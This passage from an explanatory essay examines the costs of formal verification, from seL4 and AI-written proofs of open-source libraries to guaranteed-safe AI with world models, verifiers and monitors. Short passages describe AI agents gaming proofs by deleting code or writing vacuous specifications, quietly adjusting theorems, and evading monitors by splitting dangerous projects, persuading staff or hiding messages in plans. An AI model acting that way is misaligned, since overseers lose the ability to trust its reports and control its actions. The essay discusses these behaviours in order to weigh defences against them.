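In slides from the same year, NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute that housed the project, put the cost of the verification at $6 million, compared with $87 million for certification at Common Criteria EAL6, a demanding security standard. The $87 million is an estimate, calculated by multiplying 8,700 lines by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line. The developers also estimated that they could verify a similar kernel in 6 person-years, because the tools already existed. Developing the kernel itself would take another 2 person-years, and the total of 8 would be twice their estimate for ordinary development with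 no assurance.

CompCert needed less proof for its size than seL4. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs have 8 times as many lines as the compiler. The ratio varies between passes and is below 4 for the inlining pass mentioned earlier. CompCert's developers wrote most of it as functional code, which rarely changes data in place, and this probably explains some of the difference. Line counts are only a rough guide to labour, since a single invariant can take weeks to find.

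### Average cost per use

Let F be the one-time proof cost, N the number of uses and v the verification cost that recurs at every use. The average cost per use is then

F/N + v.

If a million devices run seL4, the $6 million proof costs $6 per device. The proof adds no cost at run time, so with ten million devices the average falls to 60 cents. For a classifier that needs a new certificate for every picture, nearly all the cost comes from producing the certificates, so more users do not reduce the cost per picture.

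If an AI system writes a program for one task and runs it once, N = 1 and the user pays all of F. Suppose the proof takes 100 million tokens at $5 per million. The table also includes run-time checks that double the running time of a one-second program, at an assumed 4 cents per processor-hour.

| Case | F | N | v | Average per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of seL4, a million devices | $6 million | 1,000,000 | 0 | $6 |
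| Proof of an AI-written program, one run | $500 | 1 | 0 | $500 |
| Proof of an AI-written program, a million runs | $500 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.05 cents |
| Run-time checks instead of a proof | 0 | Any | 0.001 cents | 0.001 cents |

On processor time alone, the program would have to run about 45 million times before the proof cost less than the checks. That comparison leaves out the value of knowing in advance that no check will fail, which may be worth far more than $500 to a hospital and nothing to someone renaming personal photos.

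For a single run, checking the result can also take less work than checking the program. If the program sorts a list, one pass through the output shows whether it is in order, and counting how often each entry appears in the input and output shows whether any are missing or duplicated. This works only if a wrong result does no harm before somebody checks it, so it doesn't help with a program that deletes files or transfers money.

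F has components that behave differently. Part of it, such as a formal model of a processor, serves many programs. If that part costs A and M programs share it, and each program's own specification and proof cost S and P, the average becomes

A/(M × N) + (S + P)/N + v,

assuming each program has N uses. For seL4, the 9 person-years of methods and tools belong to A. Language models reduce P most directly. But if a person spends an hour at $100 writing and checking the specification, even a free proof leaves a one-off program with a verification cost of $100.

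Each new version of a program needs at least some proof repair, so N includes only the uses between one version and the next. A large F can be worthwhile for a library that changes every month and runs billions of times between changes, but not for an internal tool that changes every day and runs ten times a day.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner on the project, the verification company Theorem, avoided most of the work of writing specifications by reusing fuzz harnesses, which are small test programs that pass random bytes to a library and check for crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain these harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, a free testing service.

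Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds the checks of AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, so that an invalid memory access or undefined operation crashes the program instead of silently corrupting data.
2. Software combines the compiled program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. It generates the theorem that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally.
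3. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel, a small program that accepts only valid proof steps, checks it.

The theorem guarantees that no check fails on any of these inputs. If a harness also compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the original, the theorem rules out a mismatch too, since a mismatch would count as a crash.

The project covered 239 harnesses, which the announcement calls entry points. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 750,000 per entry point on average. It gives 600,000 lines as typical for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Each verification took over 100 million tokens.

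No realistic number of specialists could have proved the same results by hand. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That figure greatly overstates the labour saved, because people write shorter proofs and because seL4's theorem, which describes what every system call does, is much stronger than the absence of crashes.

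### Patched libraries

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library. The software then generated a new theorem for the patched program, which Claude proved. A model could misuse patching by deleting difficult code to make the proof easier, since a program that does nothing can't crash. The developers therefore penalized patches, rewarded proofs about which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

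The process exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that has since received an official vulnerability number. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem covers only the patched version, so users of the old version get no guarantee until the maintainers adopt the change.

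Anthropic also tried stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Standard Python has no complete formal definition, so the description itself could not be proved correct. The developers tested it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

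### What the theorems leave out

The formal model covers only a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in. OpenNET lists concurrency, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the risks the proofs don't cover. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load them dynamically together with glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

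Moving the method to that setting is hard. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that, before its main function starts, a plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl, the simpler library in Anthropic's proofs. The function that compares two strings has 14 instructions with 4 branches in musl on RISC-V, while the version glibc selected on Leip's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

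Leip's team proved a meaningful security property of a complete x86 program with glibc within about six weeks. Their theorem assumes, among other conditions, one specific processor and no outside interference with the process. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as every run that reaches the main function ends as specified.

A more basic limitation comes from the harnesses. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with an invented library that reads data in pieces. Suppose a stream holds 64 bytes and a program requests 40. The library copies 40 and moves its position forward. If the program requests another 40, the library should stop after the remaining 24, but it compares the request with the total of 64 and copies all 40, reading 16 bytes past the end. A harness that opens the stream, reads once and closes it never triggers this error. Even if this harness is proved not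 to crash on any input, an ordinary program that reads twice can still trigger the error.

To see how common such gaps are, they examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For the JSON library cjson it was 6.5%, and for two libraries it was zero. These percentages understate how much code the proofs cover, because one public function can call many internal ones. But a function counts as covered even if the harness uses it in only one way.

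The theorems may also share a weakness of AddressSanitizer, which does not detect a stray write that lands inside another valid object. Such a write might not crash the program, so a proof that the program does not crash would not necessarily rule it out.

### Speed of machine-verified programs

The proofs add no running time, but they describe programs that contain sanitizers. AddressSanitizer alone typically doubles running time, which few users would accept in production. Lim and colleagues say that the method also proves "trace-equivalent" behaviour across builds of their example. If this extends to a build without sanitizers, users can avoid the slowdown and keep the guarantee. Patches can also add a little running time, for example by inserting a missing bounds check.

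*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents at Google DeepMind that verified libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents proved, among other things, that stealing a user's keys does not reveal earlier messages. The proof applies to the unmodified machine code, so verification did not slow the code down.

AI-written proofs may also make programs faster, as proofs written by people did at AWS. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models, consists of assembly code for six processor families, with proofs in Lean that it is correct and constant-time. Its developers say the proofs let them optimize as aggressively as they like, and claim "exceptional performance" in a comparison with OpenSSL and AWS-LC. A few years ago, writing and verifying separate assembly for every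 algorithm on six kinds of processor would have been far too much work for a small team.

### How often models succeed

Progress has been quick. Willison (2025) cites a JetBrains study from March 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved promising results in Dafny, Verus and Nagini, a verifier for Python. Much research at that time aimed at smaller parts of the job. The Dafny project's dafny-annotator, for example, uses a language model to add the hints Dafny's automatic solver needs when it fails on its own. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". By October 2026, Claude was writing proofs of several hundred thousand lines.

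A success rate for proofs measures only whether the checker accepts them. Whether a model has stated the right theorem is a separate question, and the results there are worse. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect several:

| Task | Accepted by the tools | Matches what people meant |
|---|---|---|
| Describing real distributed systems in TLA+, a specification language | Nearly 100% have correct syntax | About 46% conformance to the actual code |
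| Translating graduate-level mathematics into Lean | 89.5% compile | 60.5% |

In the first task, Claude had to describe how etcd implements the Raft protocol. It produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but described little of etcd's implementation. In Verus, model-written specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Other language models, acting as judges, missed a quarter of these failures.

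One example in their article shows how a false statement can get a valid proof. The original claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, though the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A model that translates mathematics into Lean declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² equals 51 or any other number. Rewarding an agent for finishing the proof encourages it to produce specifications like this.

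### What becomes scarce

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects cheap proofs to bring verification into ordinary software development. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs have so far cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that this will change as models learn to write proofs. A model that makes things up does little harm, because the proof checker rejects invalid steps and the model has to try again. AI-written code also increases the demand for proofs, since people would rather not review all of it themselves. Kleppmann concedes that specifications will then become the hard part, but considers writing one "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand.

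Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification and so benefits if it stays difficult. They agree that AI makes proofs easier to produce and finds real bugs. They cite Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who asked an AI model to formalize a software package and got 16 fixes from a few short prompts. But they say the bottleneck has moved to specifications and formal models, because a proof checker cannot establish whether a formal model matches the real program or whether the theorem expresses what people wanted. For a queue shared by several threads, someone has to decide whether memory allocation can fail, which operations are atomic, and whether items must leave in the order they arrived, and if those choices are wrong, a valid proof will not show that the real queue works as intended.

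The two sides disagree more about how much work remains than about where it lies. seL4's figures seem to support Kleppmann in one respect. The abstract specification took 4 person-months, about a sixtieth of the time spent on proofs, so most of the human work would have disappeared if machines had written all the proofs. However, the attempt to prove the first version led to those 300 changes, many of them fixes for bugs that people noticed because they were struggling with the proof. If an agent writes the proof instead, it has to report such mistakes rather than quietly adjust the theorem, or people have to find them in some other way.

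The 123-library project came ten months after Kleppmann's article. It confirmed one step in the article's argument, that models would soon write proofs without expert guidance at each step. It is much weaker evidence for the main prediction, that verification will become mainstream, because an AI company and a verification company did the work, not the libraries' own developers. The project also dealt with one of Tolmach and Klaus's two concerns, because software derived the theorem directly from the compiled program and no language model had to describe the libraries. People still have to trust a model of the processor and operating system, but the work of checking that model can be reused for many programs.

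The results support Tolmach and Klaus on specifications. The project could scale because it used existing tests and a property that almost every program should have, the absence of crashes. But the harnesses missed most of the libraries' functionality.

Lim and colleagues tried to fix this with AI agents that read each library's code and documentation and write a broader harness. For the invented library above, the new harness can open, read and close streams in any permitted order and with any permitted length, so attempting a proof would expose the error. Across the 29 libraries, the new harnesses call 89.3% of the public functions. The researchers inspected every harness and did not have to rewrite any, which suggests that agents can write good specifications too, at least for crashes. They also found new bugs by using the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing.

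But nobody has yet proved the theorems that these harnesses define. The old harnesses make a fixed series of calls, which a prover can follow one by one. The new ones allow a series of any length, so the prover has to find an invariant that holds after every call. In the example, the invariant is just that the position never passes the end of the stream. A real library needs invariants about memory ownership and internal state, all at the level of machine code. Finding invariants took up most of seL4's first proof step, and the new harnesses make it necessary again, although Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has shifted from proving theorems to deciding which theorems to prove.

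Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that some software has no clear specification. A database can have an exact one, but nobody can fully define a correct user interface. Keles also worries about who will check all the new claims. When a verified system took years to build, other researchers reviewed it and built on it, and still found bugs. They can't give every system that much attention if the amount of verified software grows a thousandfold, which is Keles's rough guess at what AI has already done.

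Even a single project can have a lot to review. Nobody needs to read the Signal proof's roughly 6.5 million lines, but people do have to trust the specifications and processor definitions it depends on. These total about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's C code. Code outside the proof can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a verified version of zlib that relied on Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need, which contained a buffer overflow. A proof about the complete compiled program would have had to cover the runtime.

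Lim and colleagues left out two of the 32 libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which encrypt much of the world's internet traffic. They did so because each library provides more than 2,000 functions, and a harness covering them all would have been too long for people to check properly.

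## What the figures imply for guaranteed-safe AI

The proofs described so far concern what happens inside a computer. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI also want guarantees about an AI system's effects outside it, for example that a power grid stays stable or that a DNA synthesizer does not produce a dangerous virus. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds such a guarantee from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification or the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit.

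Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide. A world model is at level 1 if it is a black-box simulator trained on data, and at level 4 if engineers have proved it consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing and fuzzing are at levels 1 to 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where developers know how much of the system's possible behaviour the verifier has not yet covered.

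### One action, step by step

Suppose an AI system controls the pumps that fill a town's 600-cubic-metre water tank. It proposes to switch the pumps off for four hours in the evening, when electricity is expensive.

1. According to the world model, the town uses between 50 and 110 cubic metres per hour.
2. The safety specification requires the tank to hold at least 200 cubic metres at all times, in case of fire.
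3. The verifier calculates the worst case, 600 − 4 × 110 = 160. This is below 200, so it refuses the plan.

The AI then proposes three hours, which leaves at least 270 cubic metres, and the verifier accepts. The town pays for an extra hour of expensive electricity, although the first plan would have left 280 cubic metres in the tank at an average use of 80 cubic metres per hour.

| Cost | Where it arises |
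|---|---|
| Accuracy | The engineers may have to replace a good demand forecast with a cruder one that the verifier can analyse |
| Delay | The pumps keep running while the AI looks for a proof and the verifier checks it |
| Compute | The AI may need several attempts to find a plan and a proof |
| Refused actions | The town loses the savings from plans that are safe but that the verifier cannot prove safe |
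| Labour | Engineers have to write the world model and the specification, and update both |

More measurements might show that the town never uses more than 95 cubic metres per hour in the evening. In the worst case, the tank would then still hold 220 cubic metres after four hours, and the verifier would accept the first plan. But if a pipe bursts and use rises to 120 cubic metres per hour, the tank falls to 120 cubic metres over the same period, even though the proof is valid.

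Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the probability that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε = 0.1%, this lower limit is 99.6% for four hours but only 0.016% for a year. The tank may be much safer than that, but the proof does not show it. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of safety for a year would require an ε of about one in 870,000.

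Safety is easier to prove over a shorter period. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the subject, describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that a simple backup controller could still take over safely. For the tank, the backup switches the pumps on. If the pumps fill the tank faster than the town can empty it, the AI may leave them off for another hour whenever the tank holds at least 310 cubic metres, since the town can use at most 110 before the next check. At average use, the tank holds 520, 440 and 360 cubic metres at the next three checks, so the pumps can stay off for all four hours. The town recovers the savings it lost when the verifier had to approve the whole plan in advance, but the verifier has to run every hour and the backup has to work.

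### Which measured costs apply

A verified program written by an AI is closest to the verified software in earlier sections. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include translating C programs into Rust with a proof that both versions do the same thing. The slowdown for such software can be small, as it was for much of the verified cryptographic code. But people chose to verify those programs because they had exact specifications and many users, whereas an AI agent may write a program for a vague task and run it once. A correct program can also do harm, since a verified pump controller will carry out the AI's plan for the tank even if that plan is dangerous.

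Proving something about the neural network itself is more like certifying a classifier, which reduced accuracy much more, by about 36 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. The framework does not require such a proof, because a verifier can check the output of a network that nobody understands. The classifier figures are therefore more relevant to a network that has to act too quickly for a separate check. Even for that network they are a rough guide, because they concern tiny changes to an image, and a network can act harmfully without any small change to its input.

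A monitor that blocks actions it cannot prove safe resembles a run-time check such as AddressSanitizer, and its overhead is likewise the time per check multiplied by the number of checks. But AddressSanitizer stops a program only when it detects a forbidden access, so it rarely interferes with a correct program. The monitor also blocks many harmless actions, and running-time measurements do not include that loss.

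The classifier results are a better guide to how many safe actions a monitor might refuse. At 8/255, the verifier certified nearly every picture on which Melis and colleagues' student network withstood attacks, but none of those it tried on the more accurate teacher. If the same pattern holds for actions, a monitor would refuse most of what an ordinary AI system proposes, but few of the safe proposals from a system trained to propose actions that can be proved safe. That training might make the proposals less useful, just as it made the student less accurate.

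None of these cases includes a proved model of the physical or social world. The proofs do depend on models of processors, disks and networks, but people designed and documented those systems. Even so, two of CompCert's descriptions of processor instructions were wrong. Rivers, patients and markets have no such documentation, and the measured cases do not show how much work it would take to model one well enough for a proof.

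A model can be useful without meeting that standard. Ammann's reply mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. Its developers represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But the simulation has no proven limit on its error, so a verifier could not use it to guarantee where the ball will go.

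### Reasons to expect a small cost

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect verified AI to run about as fast as unverified AI. They argue that neural networks are unusually good at learning but have no special advantage once trained. Other AI tools could extract the learned algorithm from the network and rewrite it as ordinary software with a proof. If this works, they write, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit", and the software might even be more efficient.

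They also point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for the proof language MetaMath has only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but dividing the proof into parts makes the search easier. If every additional step doubles the number of candidates, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have only about two million in total.

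The earlier cases support part of this argument. A finished proof adds no running time, and language models can now find very long proofs. But none of those cases involved turning a large language model into ordinary software with the same abilities. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI system may need human-level intelligence before it can express all its knowledge as code, so they also suggest having a second AI study the first one's network.

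Their claim about performance also leaves out the cost of the surrounding infrastructure. They want powerful chips to refuse any program that lacks a proof, so users of those chips could no longer run their existing unproved software. They accept "possibly large amounts of expense" and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world's annual output was about $105 trillion at the time.

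Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall because developers can reuse world models and specifications, but would have to repeat thorough testing for every new AI system. Reuse spreads a one-time cost over many systems, just as reusing a proof does. The saving depends on how long a world model stays accurate. A model of a processor can last as long as people use that processor, but a model of an electricity market may need changes whenever a large new customer arrives. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which would make world models outdated sooner.

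### Keeping expensive checks for dangerous actions

The total cost could also be small if only a few actions need a proof. An AI agent that renames a file can do little damage, while one that changes the settings of a power station can do a lot. Let f be the share of the work that needs the expensive check, and let k be the cost of a checked action relative to an unchecked one. The total cost relative to a system without checks is then

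1 + f(k − 1).

If checking makes 1% of actions take 100 times as long as normal, the system's total running time is 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.99 times normal, or about double. If only 0.1% of actions need the check, the total rises by about 10%.

| Share checked | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9x | 10.9x | 1,001x |
| 1% | 1.09x | 1.99x | 101x |
| 0.1% | 1.01x | 1.10x | 11x |
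| 0.01% | 1.00x | 1.01x | 2.0x |

The last column is realistic for some methods, since randomized smoothing typically runs a network 10,000 times or more for each certificate.

The share f has to be measured in computing, not in number of actions, because dangerous actions may be large ones, such as moving a bank's database to a new system. If 1% of actions use 20% of the computing, and checking them multiplies their computing by 100, the total is 20.8 times the normal amount. The average also doesn't show how long individual actions are delayed. An action that normally takes one second takes 100 seconds with the check, which is fine for a database but too slow for a controller that has to respond every second.

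The argument also assumes that dangerous actions can be identified with little extra computing. Suppose 0.1% of actions are dangerous, and a screening program catches 99% of them but flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 5.1% of all actions, so at k = 100 the total rises from 1.10x to 6.0x. If screening an action takes a tenth as much computing as the action itself, the total is 6.1x. Keeping that total below 2x would require a false-alarm rate below about 0.8%.

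In a million actions, this program would also miss ten dangerous ones. A proven limit on the risk therefore requires a proven limit on the share of dangerous actions that the screening misses. If the screening program is a neural network, its developers face the same problems as those of certified classifiers. Screening is harder still if the AI system acts to evade the checks, because it could divide a dangerous project into steps that each look harmless.

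Restricting access avoids much of this difficulty. The water company can give the AI no direct connection to the pumps and send every pump command through the verifier, so nobody has to guess which actions are dangerous. A kernel like seL4 can provably enforce the separation. This works for harm that requires access to particular equipment, but less well for harm through ordinary communication, since an email from the AI could persuade an employee to switch the pumps off by hand.

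An approved plan could also contain a hidden message. In the reply, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct answer, so that the AI can only give that answer or none. For the tank, the company could ask for the largest whole number of hours that the verifier will accept in advance. With the first world model, the only correct answer is three. Uniqueness could be much harder, or impossible, to prove for a longer plan with many acceptable versions.

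### Dickson's critique

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that no practical amount of work will produce strong guarantees against the most serious threats in the near term, mainly because a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

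Modelling biology would be much harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating whole human bodies for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating one would also require detailed data about its initial state. Researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

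Ammann replies that a world model must be correct but need not be precise. The limit of 110 cubic metres per hour is correct even though it does not predict how much water the town will use tonight. For a virus, the verifier could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus enter. With 10 viral proteins and, say, 3,000 human ones, that means 30,000 small simulations instead of one enormous one. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect a person. Ammann adds that current technology cannot do everything the larger plan requires, and that the test would reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

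A commenter on Dickson's article objects that the original proposals were narrower still. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Comparing each order with a list of those pathogens would take little computing and reject few useful orders, but it would not stop a new virus that isn't on the list. By comparison, the protein test rejects some valuable medicine, and the full simulation needs far more computing power than present computers have.

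Readers of the reply disagreed about whether useful models of the middle kind are possible. One commenter called the idea "risible". Another thought much of the plan would arrive too late to matter, but that AI could help with the software security part.

Dickson also expected AI to help little with modelling before it becomes superintelligent. The rapid progress in machine-written proofs since then does not settle whether he was right about modelling, because he had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for counterexamples while people check the results. The success of the 123-library project is weak evidence about modelling a human body, because people and software could describe the project's processor and operating system exactly.

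Dickson also objects that a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer still has to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. Dickson expects this to require continuous physical inspection. Ammann proposes cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware, which might replace some inspections but would have to be built into every machine.

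Dickson and Ammann largely agree about chatbots. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot will never spread misinformation, since the developer cannot know who will read an answer, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. Ammann does not consider guaranteed-safe AI promising for chatbots either, but recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

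A company that insisted on guarantees everywhere would therefore have to give up some kinds of work. A commenter on the reply asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI could do only tasks with formal proofs. If the answer were 30%, 70% of the value would be lost, however fast the verified systems ran. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified tools but calls building them instead of generally capable AI "uncompetitive".

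### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA, a British government research funder, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to test these ideas in practice. The programme aimed to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs, so that AI could improve critical infrastructure with safety assurances like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation (ARIA, 2024). Balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so a 1% saving would have been worth £70 million a year.

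The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes that it cancelled a plan to train specialized AI models because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA moved £18 million from that plan to tools for modelling and proof, and later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

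Neither decision was a finding that guarantees sacrifice too much accuracy or speed. The programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the new direction to the pace of AI progress and to a lower chance that countries would agree in time that powerful AI should act only through a verifier. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it is funding eight projects with £22 million in total, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A further call, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for security software ready for practical use.

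These projects should produce more evidence about verified software, where the effects on accuracy and speed are already best known. Evidence about physical systems will have to come from the first-round projects that ARIA allowed to continue. One of those teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's thesis and programme page give budgets and aims, but no figures for how well a controller performs with and without a guarantee.

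For the water tank, a fair test would compare the electricity bill under three arrangements: the AI alone, the AI with a verifier and backup, and the company's current fixed schedule. Suppose the AI alone saves £100 a day compared with the schedule, and the verifier rejects plans that account for £15 of that. The guarantee then costs 15% of the savings. But if the regulator does not allow an unverified AI to control the pumps, the company's real alternative is the fixed schedule, and the verified system saves it £85 a day before the cost of building and running the verifier.
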